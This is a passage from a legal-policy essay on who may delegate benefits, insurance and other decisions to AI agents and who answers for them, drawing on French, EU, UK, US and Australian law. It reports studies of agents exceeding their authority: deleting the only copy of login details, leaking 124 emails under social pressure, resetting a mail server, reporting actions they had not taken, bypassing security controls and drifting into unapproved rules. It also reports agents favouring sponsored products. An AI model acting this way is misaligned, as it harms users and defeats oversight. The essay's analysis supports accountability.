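France's Constitutional Council focused more on who controls the rules than on discretion. In decision 2018-765 DC (June 2018), it reviewed a law that let public bodies base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law on the understanding that the responsible body defines the rules and criteria in advance. That body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the body's control and validation.

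The law the Council approved also requires a public body to tell people that it used an algorithm and to be able to explain, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. The body can't rely on an algorithm alone to answer an administrative appeal or to make decisions using sensitive data such as health records. The Council's decision remains binding, and the duty to explain is part of France's data protection statute.

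The decision doesn't ban all machine learning, though some people read it that way. A model that learned from past cases, but stopped learning before the office tested and approved it, doesn't revise its own rules. An AI agent, however, can start applying new rules even if its underlying model stays the same. Suppose the benefits agent keeps notes on old claims and consults them when deciding new ones. In March it notes that payslips from a certain employer are unreliable, and by May it is refusing people who work there, under a rule that nobody approved. A supplier that replaces the model overnight causes a similar problem, although then the algorithm hasn't revised itself.

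The agent would fail the French test even if its new rule were a good one. The employer may issue unreliable payslips, and the refusals may be more accurate than before, but nobody accountable for the office adopted the rule. Better AI would therefore not remove the reason for this test, though it could make the test easier to pass if researchers found a dependable way to explain how a model reached a particular result.

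Austria's explanatory notes come close to the French position. According to Cornelißen, authorities will usually have to exclude self-learning systems and must retest and reapprove a system whenever they adapt it to a change in the law.

### Article 22 and the human signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need authorisation in law, because people who need the money have little freedom to refuse consent. Austria's legislators intend the country's two-week right of objection to satisfy Article 22,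 according to Cornelißen.

The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment made it harder to get around the word "solely" by having a human sign every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a score, and a lender then turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the decision, and the lender would have had to but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

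This is nearly the opposite of the U.S. Supreme Court's approach to rubber-stamping. It was enough for that court that the FCC could reject the company's figures, even if it rarely did, whereas the Court of Justice looked at how much the score shaped the outcome, which is a matter of real authority. The courts were applying very different law, one on who may exercise public power and the other on personal data, so their answers don't conflict. But in the EU, an officer's signature may not be enough to take an office's refusals outside Article 22. SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and it is less certain how the judgment applies to an agent and officers in the same office. The court's concern about evasion seems to apply there too, and an influence score near 0.96 on the closed-file test could be used as evidence against the office.

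The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now let software alone make most decisions that use ordinary personal data, as long as it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, so a UK office would find it much easier to automate a refusal based on savings than one based on a medical report. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't exempt it from these rules either.

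The EU may be moving in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations can make automated decisions, so an office should check the article's current text before relying on it.

People who defend Article 22 often appeal to dignity, but dignity seems a better argument for letting a claimant put her case to a person who can change the outcome than for banning software from making the initial decision. They argue that she is entitled to have another person consider her case before the state takes away her income, and that having a machine process her file treats her as an object, even if the answer is right. This assumes that the person really does consider her case. An officer with 90 seconds per file doesn't show her much respect, and plenty of claimants would rather have a quick, correct answer from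 software.

### California's rule for health coverage

Health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025.

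It makes sense to restrict refusals more than approvals, because wrongly refusing a scan may harm the patient's health, while wrongly approving one costs the insurer money. Insurers also save money by refusing, so they have less reason to look for wrongful refusals. Without the words "delay" and "modify", an insurer could leave a request unanswered, or approve three sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twelve.

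The rule is partly about accuracy, because a clinician may notice something the software missed. Better AI could remove this reason more easily than any of the others. If software became clearly more accurate than the reviewing clinicians, the rule would start to cause mistakes. The rule also protects accountability, because a physician, unlike software, can lose their licence.

Neither reason counts for much if the clinician doesn't read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests under their own names over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

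### The trouble with human discretion

Human decisions can be very slow. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2024), a German council that advises the government on the burden of regulation, notes that housing benefit claims at times took half a year on average. Knowing that a person will consider her case is little comfort to a claimant who can't pay her rent while she waits.

They can also be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another. Differences between the applicants could explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it. If the outcome of a discretionary decision depends on which judge hears the case, it is hard to call that decision an individual judgement about the claimant.

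Bias is also harder to find in people. An office can give its agent the same file twice, changing only the claimant's name, and see whether the decision changes, but an officer would probably remember the file. However, Fehmel warns that automation can move bias from individual decisions into the programming, where it may spread to every case, just as a misreading of payslips would.

Software can also be unsafe when the rule it applies is simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically averaged people's annual income across fortnights to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. Averaging involves no discretion, but it was the wrong way to calculate fortnightly income, and the government unlawfully pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts. A test like Germany's, based only on discretion, might not have prevented this, although Germany's separate requirement for legal permission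 might have.

These problems defeat a general preference for human decisions, but they don't show that software should have the final say. If an agent and an officer make different mistakes, the two together can do better than either alone. Suppose 60 of the agent's 1,500 proposed refusals are wrong, and officers with 15 minutes to review each proposed refusal catch 40 of the wrong ones and miss 20. At £12,000 a month, the reviews cost £300 for each wrongful refusal prevented. The benefit shrinks if the officers also overturn correct refusals, or if the same documents tend to fool both them and the agent.

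Austria's approach would be cheaper. Suppose the agent sends the refusals itself and 300 people object, including 20 of the 60 it wrongly refused. Having officers review the 300 cases would cost £2,400, or £120 per corrected error if they decide every case correctly. But the other 40 people wrongly refused would get nothing, and the 20 may have gone weeks without money. The people who don't object may also be the ones who most need help, such as those who can't understand the letter.

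### Payments and refusals at the benefits office

The tests give quite different results for the office's decisions. The table compares a payment under a fixed rule with two kinds of refusal. It applies § 35a and the Californian rule as if they covered benefits, and its results are for an agent that uses no sensitive data.

| Test | Payment under a fixed rule | Refusal because savings exceed the limit | Refusal because a form was late without good reason |
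|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 35a | Agent may decide if a law permits it | Agent may decide if a law permits it | Officer must decide |
| France | Agent may decide if the office controls and can explain its rules | Same as for the payment | Agent may decide only if the office has defined the criteria in advance |
| EU, Article 22 | Agent needs authorisation in law, with safeguards | Same as for the payment | Same as for the payment |
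| UK rules since 2026 | Agent may decide if claimants can contest it and reach a human | Same as for the payment | Same as for the payment, if other law lets software use the discretion |
| California's approach | Agent may decide | Officer must decide | Officer must decide |

Payments are the best candidates for automation, and some governments already want to pay people who haven't applied. Parlament Österreich lists Austria's family allowance as an existing example, and BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, plans to do the same with child benefit. This could help many people who now miss out. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat reports that Germany's child supplement, for families on low incomes, reaches only a third of those entitled to it.

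The agent could therefore make most of the office's 8,500 monthly payments on its own, if the law allows it. A payment that depends on an open rule should still go to an officer, because being generous with public money also takes discretion. The office should borrow California's wording and count anything less than full payment on time as a refusal. Otherwise the agent could reduce an award, or leave a difficult claim in a queue, without an officer deciding to. Where its statute allows, the office could also agree not to recover an overpayment if the agent made the mistake and the claimant gave accurate information.

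Officers should decide the refusals that depend on whether a claimant had a good reason. The agent can still find evidence such as a hospital letter and point out the relevant dates. It would be better if it didn't recommend an outcome, at least until the office knows how strongly the agent's recommendations influence officers.

Refusals based on the savings limit are harder to classify. If the savings figure is right, there is only one correct decision, and most of the tests allow automation in some form. But the figure may be out of date or include money that the claimant is holding for somebody else, and a refusal could leave her without an income. At first, officers should decide these cases too. Reviewing every refusal and reduction would take only 15% of the time needed to review every decision. If the office can't pay for that, the agent could send the claimant the savings figure it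 found and keep paying her for two weeks while she checks it. An officer would then decide any case where she disputes the figure. The agent would still decide the claims of people who don't reply, so the office would need legal authority for those refusals.

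## Who can receive delegated authority and who answers for it

Even where the law lets software decide a benefits claim, somebody has to answer for the result. A claimant whose payments stop needs a person or body to complain to, and sometimes one to sue. This is fairly simple when the delegate is human, because an official who decides badly can lose her job and a manager who steals can go to prison. An AI agent has no job, money or freedom to lose, so those who could answer for its decisions are the benefits office, the officials who run the agent and the company that supplies it.

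### Could software be one of the minister's officials?

The Carltona principle, which makes an official's decision count as the minister's own, comes from a 1943 case. A wartime ministry had requisitioned a food factory, and the owners objected that a civil servant had ordered this without the minister considering it, but they lost. Lord Greene added that ministers also answer to Parliament for their choice of official, for example if they leave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

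Courts later applied the Carltona principle to very serious decisions. *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, a 2020 essay on how the principle might accommodate AI, gives the examples of winding up a company and deporting someone. In the deportation case, Oladehinde, Lord Griffiths said the decision had to be made by "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility.

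R v Adams (2020) made the principle less dependable. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial, and a court convicted him of trying to escape. Decades later he challenged the convictions because a junior minister, not the Secretary of State, had made the internment order. The UK Supreme Court agreed that the Secretary of State had to make such orders personally, which would not have been an impossible burden, and quashed the convictions.

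Lord Kerr also suggested, provisionally, that in other cases courts should not presume that officials may act for a minister, but should look at the statute's framework and wording and at how grave the consequences of the power are. He didn't need this view to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts. According to the essay, this view leaves officials guessing which decisions are grave enough. Approving a breathalyser sounds routine, and an older case let officials do it, but a badly calibrated one could send an innocent driver to prison for six months. Stopping someone's benefit is less grave than interning them, but they could still lose their home.

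There is a decent case for treating software as one more official. No minister could personally decide 10,000 renewals a month, and Parliament can question a minister about a program as easily as about a civil servant. Software also has no legal identity, so treating its decisions as the minister's is less of a fiction than treating a civil servant's decisions that way.

But the minister has to be able to answer the questions. If a refusal looks odd, she can ask the official who made it to explain. An official who thinks an instruction is unlawful can also object before it harms anyone. An AI agent has no seniority, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the refusal.

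The essay also gives an example of bias. A recruitment program that is right about 90% of applicants could be right about everyone in a majority group that makes up 90% of applicants and wrong about everyone else. According to the essay, a minister probably could not hand decisions to a machine without first making sure that the decisions are fair and that somebody can explain them. That seems right, and it is a hard condition for a language model to meet.

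Legislation can establish who answers for a computer's decisions without extending Carltona. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Australian social security law treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head, who must have control of the program. Both provisions are older than today's language models, and neither ensures that anybody can explain a refusal, but a claimant can tell from them whose refusal it is. If the benefits office has a provision like these, it should rely on that rather than on Carltona.

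### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Without such a provision, an automated letter may not contain a decision. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian owed tax plus interest. The tax office agreed by letter to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and said this included the interest. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. An officer had typed some details into a system that produced standard letters, and he hadn't read the letter before it went out.

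Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had never concluded that the tax office would waive the interest, so the letter contained no decision to waive it, whatever the wording suggested.

Justice Duncan Kerr, a different judge from the Lord Kerr in Adams, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must adapt now that technology has changed how offices decide things, sometimes with no human thought involved. He also argued that it would undermine administrative law if an office could send someone what looks like a decision and later disown it because of what an officer had or hadn't thought.

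The majority's rule is reasonable for slips, since a badly worded template probably shouldn't write off a tax debt. The rule works much worse for an agent that decides claims alone, which the majority did not have to consider. If the benefits agent sends 1,500 letters refusing or reducing benefits and no officer thinks about any of them, the office has arguably made no decisions. A claimant could then have nothing to appeal against. She could also argue that the office must keep paying her, since nobody has refused her claim. Kerr's approach avoids both results, although the office would still need a way to correct obvious mistakes.

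### A subordinate or an outsider

The officials in these cases worked for the minister or the tax office, but an AI agent often comes from a company outside the organisation that uses it. United States Telecom Association v FCC (2004) shows why that might matter. Congress had told the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, to decide which parts of the established phone companies' networks their rivals could lease. The FCC passed some of these decisions to state regulators, but a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't.

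The court presumed that an agency may delegate a power to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. It presumed that an agency may not delegate to outsiders unless the agency can show that Congress authorised it. Its main reason was accountability. An agency clearly remains responsible for its own staff, but it is less clear who is responsible when an outside body decides, and that body may not share the agency's goals. Outsiders can still gather facts and give advice, provided the agency doesn't approve what they send without reviewing it.

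A vendor's model works on an office's files and under the office's name, much as a member of staff would. But the vendor may be able to change the model overnight, and may have given it standing instructions that the office has never seen.

Whether the model resembles a subordinate or an outsider depends partly on who could change its future refusals without the office's permission. If the office runs a fixed version of the model on its own servers, writes the instructions itself and tests every update before accepting it, nobody outside can change them. The model then looks like a subordinate, although it still reflects what the vendor taught it in training. If the vendor hosts the model and updates it at will, the vendor has a say in what counts as a good reason for a late form. The court's worry about outsiders then applies, and the office should look for a statute that permits the arrangement.

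Using a model that only recommends is legally safer. Such a model resembles the private company in FCC v. Consumers' Research, whose figures had no effect until the FCC approved them. The comparison holds only if the officers actually make the decisions.

### Why agency law treats a program as an instrument

In private dealings, agency requires mutual consent as well as control, so the restaurant manager could have turned the job down. The Restatement also requires the agent to be a legal person, such as a human being or a company, which excludes software.

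Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense. The Restatement of Agency says that "at present" computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The words "at present" leave room for a different rule, and the Restatement cites only one article in support of its position. Some scholars disagree with that position because agency law already deals with delegates who use their own judgement and sometimes ignore instructions. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

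For now, the law treats a refusal that an office sends through an AI agent as the office's own act, much as if it had used a franking machine. This may be better for claimants than treating the AI as a legal agent, which could give the office two arguments it can't make about a machine. First, a principal can often avoid liability for what an agent did outside both its actual and its apparent authority, so an office could argue that it wasn't responsible for a bizarre refusal. Second, Kolt quotes a warning from Matthew Oliver, who studies how the law should treat algorithms, that operators could escape liability by failing to control their software, because liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how closely the principal controls it.

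The instrument view also has a gap, because negligence law may leave a victim without compensation when an office uses a machine carefully and the machine still causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that a rule limited to foreseeable harm suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### How much of agency law is worth keeping

Scholars who deny that software can be a legal agent still disagree about what agency law can offer. Kolt uses it mainly to spot problems. AI agents, like human ones, know things their principals don't, have discretion and may serve somebody else's interests. The usual remedies work less well on AI agents. Paying a chief executive in shares can make them care about the shareholders' profits, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. Giving it a financial interest of its own would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries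 to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they can't do the task, which better incentives won't fix.

Monitoring is also harder when the agent works faster than any human can follow. Punishment does little to deter an AI agent, since software has no savings to forfeit and by default doesn't fear prison. Kolt therefore wants better records of what AI agents do, identifiers that show when one is involved, and liability for the people and companies behind them.

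Agency law is more useful here. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for carelessly selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The rule would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If the benefits agent misreads payslips from people with two jobs, the vendor could have caught the error in testing and the office could have caught it by checking a sample of cases, so both might pay.

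Agency law holds an agent with special skills to a higher standard. But Kolt worries that if the same rule covered AI agents built for one field, the richest developers might avoid building them and leave the work to smaller companies whose products are less safe.

Desai and Riedl (2025), a legal scholar and a computer scientist, are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents*. They argue that the way programs interact can constrain AI agents, perhaps better than rules constrain human agents. For instance, the benefits office's payment system could reject any payment above the legal maximum, whatever the agent had concluded. They oppose legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the software does. In a companion paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, they compare the implied authority of a human agent with the problem of getting software to do what its user meant. Both involve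 filling gaps in incomplete instructions. But they find that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, both central to agency law.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues are the most sceptical. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it and the user. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they argue that AI agents can't meet four duties that human agents owe: to be loyal, to tell the principal what she would want to know, to take the care a competent agent would take, and to obey lawful instructions while refusing unlawful ones.

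Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as shopping advisers, and most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Shapira and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing data such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner told it the request was urgent. Another agent reset a mail server to delete one email.

Better models could make these accidents rarer, so the accidents are weak grounds for a permanent conclusion. The point about several controllers should hold for longer, because a very capable agent could still favour its vendor's interests if the vendor built it to, and the office might never notice. Cheong and colleagues also note that there is no profession of AI agents to set a standard of care. A court can't learn from a benchmark score how a careful agent would have behaved. This matters less for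 the benefits office, which can compare its agent with a competent officer handling the same claim.

Desai and Riedl, Kolt, and Cheong and colleagues all want people or companies to answer for AI agents. They disagree mostly about how far existing rules can achieve this. Desai and Riedl trust technical limits more than the others do. Kolt would adapt the rule on careless selection and supervision. Cheong and colleagues doubt that even the rule making employers liable for their staff fits, because courts ask whether an employee was acting within the job and consider things like drunkenness or personal motives, which software doesn't have. But Cheong and colleagues accept the idea behind the rule, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

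They suggest statutes that give each company in the supply chain its own duties. For some kinds of harm, a company would be liable even if it had taken care. Where the company holds the evidence, it might have to prove that it wasn't at fault. This would help claimants a good deal, since a person who has lost her benefit has no practical way to find out which of four companies caused the mistake.

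### The company behind the software

If software can't be a legal agent, the company that supplies it might be. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a hypothetical literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to email publishers pitches for new authors' books. An author who signs up has an agency relationship with LitAI, not with its AI agents.

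The program can't be LitAI's subagent either. A subagent is personally responsible to the author and has to put her interests above LitAI's, but the program has nothing to pay with, and LitAI's instructions to it may override hers. The earlier paper therefore concludes that the provider has to be the agent and take full responsibility for what the program does.

Mobley v Workday tests a similar question in court. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down, one of them less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that it wasn't his prospective employer.

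In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's main claims against Workday go ahead. American discrimination law can treat an employer's agent as an employer. The court reasoned that if employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates, Workday could be their agent. It contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet or email program, which carries out the employer's choices without taking part in them. In May 2025 the court also let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings only allowed the case to continue, and Mobley still had to prove discrimination.

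The court treated the company, not the program, as the possible agent, so its reasoning doesn't depend on software being able to consent. Without that reasoning, an employer could blame the vendor's software for a rejection, and the vendor could reply that it employs nobody. The ruling concerned the wording of discrimination statutes, though, and a benefits claimant might not have a similar statute to rely on.

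A vendor's liability should add to the office's and not replace it. Vendors often use their contracts to limit what they will pay. If the benefits office agrees to a cap of £50,000 and a faulty update costs claimants £200,000, the office should pay the other £150,000, because the claimants never saw the contract.

### A trustee's three duties

Trust law sets out what a careful principal should do. A trustee manages property for other people, such as a family's savings for the children. American law traditionally barred trustees from delegating investment decisions, but the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that most states have adopted, allows it. Under section 9, the trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the delegate, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the delegate's work.

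Selecting an agent well may be easier when the agent is software. A trustee choosing an investment manager has to rely on references and past results, while the benefits office can try its agent on 5,000 closed claims before giving it a live one. As Kolt warns, success at general tasks doesn't show that an AI agent can do a specialised one, so the test should use the office's own files. The office also has to repeat the test, because a human manager changes little from one day to the next, but a vendor can change the model overnight and in effect give the office a new agent.

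Setting terms is less reliable. A human manager can ask about unclear terms and knows she may be sued if she breaks them. An AI agent can also ask, if it notices the problem, but it faces no penalty for breaking them. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that models miss more instructions as constraints multiply and interactions get longer. The most important terms should therefore also be built into the systems around the agent, as with the payment limit.

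Periodic review works for an investment manager partly because she could lose her clients, licence or reputation if she misbehaves between reviews. The benefits agent faces none of these losses. If it wrongly refuses 60 people a month and the office reviews its work every quarter, up to 180 people may lose money before anyone checks. The office should review the agent more often than a trustee would review a reputable manager, and immediately after any update.

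So the three duties still make sense without a delegate who can be sued or shamed, but they have to provide more of the protection. Under Section 9, a trustee who carries out all three duties is not liable for the delegate's decisions. This is fair to the children because the manager owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the state's courts by accepting the job. If she is careless, the trust can recover the money from her.

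Software can't take the investment manager's place in that bargain. If the benefits office could escape liability by choosing, instructing and reviewing its agent carefully, a claimant harmed by a mistake the agent made anyway would have nobody to pay her. The vendor could fill that gap by accepting the same liability as the investment manager. It would also have a reputation to protect, and Kolt notes an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. Unless the vendor accepts that liability, the office should have to choose, instruct and review its agent as carefully as a trustee would, and still be liable for the agent's mistakes.

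### The FCA leaves the duty with the firm

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set out similar expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026. According to Albu, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

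Vendors also need authorisation if their agents do regulated work, such as giving financial advice or arranging credit, even if they call themselves technology providers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product can come under regulation as it grows, for example when an app that only displays financial information gains new functions.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank will need to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. It should consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who bears the loss if a payment is wrong. In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent work within limits they set in advance.

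None of this creates a new kind of legal person or a new regime for AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the Senior Managers Regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Firms may need that clarification, because a rule that makes a manager responsible doesn't specify how much checking is enough. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains in Investment Week that the FCA's recent findings on good practice reveal little about what it expects.

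The existing regime contains part of an answer. When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the senior manager in charge of that area if she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. The firm can be liable even if she took them all. This keeps the fair part of the trustee's bargain, because it protects a careful manager without leaving the customer uncompensated.

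The benefits office could copy this arrangement. It would correct any wrongful refusal and compensate the claimant for their loss, whoever caused the mistake, and then recover what it could from the vendor. One named official would answer for whether the office had selected the agent carefully, set sensible terms and reviewed its work. She would need the power to reject updates and switch the agent off, since otherwise she would be blamed for decisions she could not prevent.

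## How to write the limits of an agent's authority

The official responsible for the benefits agent has to define its authority, but she can't list every act that processing a claim might involve. Principals have the same problem with human delegates, so they state the main points and leave the delegate to work out the rest, within limits set by agency law.

### Express and implied authority

A delegate's actual authority includes express authority to do what the principal told her to do and implied authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) uses the example of someone asked to repair brakes. She can presumably order the parts without asking, but she can't open a research laboratory to develop better brakes.

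Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the delegate has to read her instructions as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and anything else she has noticed. If she knows the principal means something unusual by a word, she must go by that meaning. Custom fills many gaps in the instructions. For instance, an auctioneer hired to sell a collection of figurines can accept bids because that is how auctions work.

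The agent's reading of an instruction also has to be up to date. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes a duty to interpret instructions faithfully, as the delegate reasonably thinks the principal would wish when the delegate acts. Suppose the restaurant owner tells her manager to buy cod every Friday and later makes the restaurant vegetarian. He should stop buying cod even if she forgets to cancel the instruction, because his authority ends once he ought to realise that she would no longer agree to the purchase.

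Courts have had to decide whether an agent's authority includes accepting contract terms for someone else. Open Casebook describes a tax and estate-planning attorney who signed a hospital admission form containing an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The court held that the attorney had no authority to agree to that for the client. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) covers a case in which roofers opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping, and the terms bound the homeowners. Opening shingles is part of a roofer's job, while hospital admissions have little to do with tax planning. AI agents constantly encounter terms and conditions, so an organisation should decide which ones its agent may accept.

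### What a model does with a vague goal

These rules rely on the delegate's judgement, and on a court that can later find that judgement unreasonable and make her pay. A model told to "process renewals efficiently" fills the gaps using patterns from its training, general rules from its developer and whatever text the office gives it. It may do this well, since it was trained on far more writing about office work than any new officer has read. But it lacks information that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's promise to a local hospital that its patients can have extra time, and it loses nothing by guessing wrong.

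An office can still use the legal test if it asks about a competent officer's reading rather than the model's beliefs. The question is then whether such an officer, given the same file and instructions, would have read the instructions as the model did.

Developers try to train models to ask when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in some details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This is close to implied authority and is a sensible aim, but agents don't reliably meet it.

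*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents tested deleted the login details. They also deleted the rubbish, so they could have received full marks on an ordinary test of coding ability.

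The researchers then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on matched scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Its rate of overstepping was 17.1% without the passage and zero with it. This is good evidence for writing limits down. But Qu and colleagues also conclude that the agent was matching its actions to the text instead of working out the boundary, so good behaviour under explicit limits is weak evidence of how an agent will act in situations those limits don't cover.

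The software around the model made an even bigger difference. OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three products that were more permissive overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. *SNARE* (2026) found a rate of 19.51% across 20 combinations of agents and models. It searched for scenarios that provoke overstepping, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Newer models may also do better than these, which are from the first half of 2026.

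People can object to an agent's conduct even when they like the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated a general-purpose agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their authorisation, a reaction the paper calls "delegation regret". An email task provoked the most regret. Even students who had explicitly asked for an action expected the agent to check with them before the final step. Others were surprised to find a schedule saved among their files, though they found it useful. In law, asking someone to send an email gives them express authority to send it, so an organisation that wants a final check has to ask for one.

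### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent doesn't handle a task the way the user expected. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts, used a language model to search for types they had missed, and ended up with 23. An automated classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Compared with human labels, the classifier was usually right when it reported a failure (precision 0.95) but missed about a third of failures (recall 0.66).

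The table shows some of the failures and the part of a written grant that could address each one.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures | What the grant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% | A limit on time and cost |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | A technical block behind the instruction |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% | A duty to ask before changing the plan |
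| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% | Records that come from other systems |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% | A stated purpose and a list of permitted acts |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Triggers for calling in a human |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% | Controls the agent cannot change |
| Created needless sub-agents or gave them too much power | 0.6% | A rule on subdelegation |

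These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Coding communities were among the largest and most active, and people tend to post about whatever annoyed or alarmed them. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the failures more of them had encountered were not the ones reported more often on Reddit.

Each survey respondent rated five types of failure. They generally considered a failure less serious if they expected it to be easier to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness, while asking for unnecessary permission scored 1.93. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, but the gap is large. It suggests that a grant should tell the agent to ask when in doubt, at least where asking would do less harm than the mistake.

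The survey also asked what people would change after a failure, and the most common answer, at 36%, was the instructions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite the instructions or check the work more. Rewriting is quick and often helps, but it is a poor remedy for an agent that has just ignored an instruction. Encouragingly, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months, though complaints about wasted time and money rose.

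### Why a power of attorney has to mention gifts

Lawyers have long had to write grants of authority for delegates whom nobody may be able to supervise. A power of attorney lets one person manage another's money and property, often because the owner expects to become too ill to do it. If an elderly man signs one that lets his nephew do "everything I could do myself", Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for American states, gives the nephew less authority than those words suggest.

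The nephew can run the bank accounts, sell shares and have the roof repaired. But he needs express permission in the document to make gifts, change who receives the life insurance, alter a trust or pass his authority to somebody else. Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) is one state's version of this rule. The rule exists because these acts can ruin the man's finances or undo his plans for who inherits, and he may be too ill to notice.

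An express grant doesn't remove every limit. According to the official comment in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), permission to make gifts is not permission to make unlimited ones, and under the statute, the delegate must consider things like the owner's history of giving. The nephew also can't use any of the listed powers to enrich himself unless the document allows it, a restriction that doesn't apply to a spouse, parent or child.

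The more serious the power, the more specific the grant must be. DeMott finds the same pattern elsewhere in agency law. A principal can agree to the relationship in broad terms, but her consent to an otherwise disloyal act counts only if the delegate has told her the important facts and the consent covers that particular act or a type of act she could reasonably expect.

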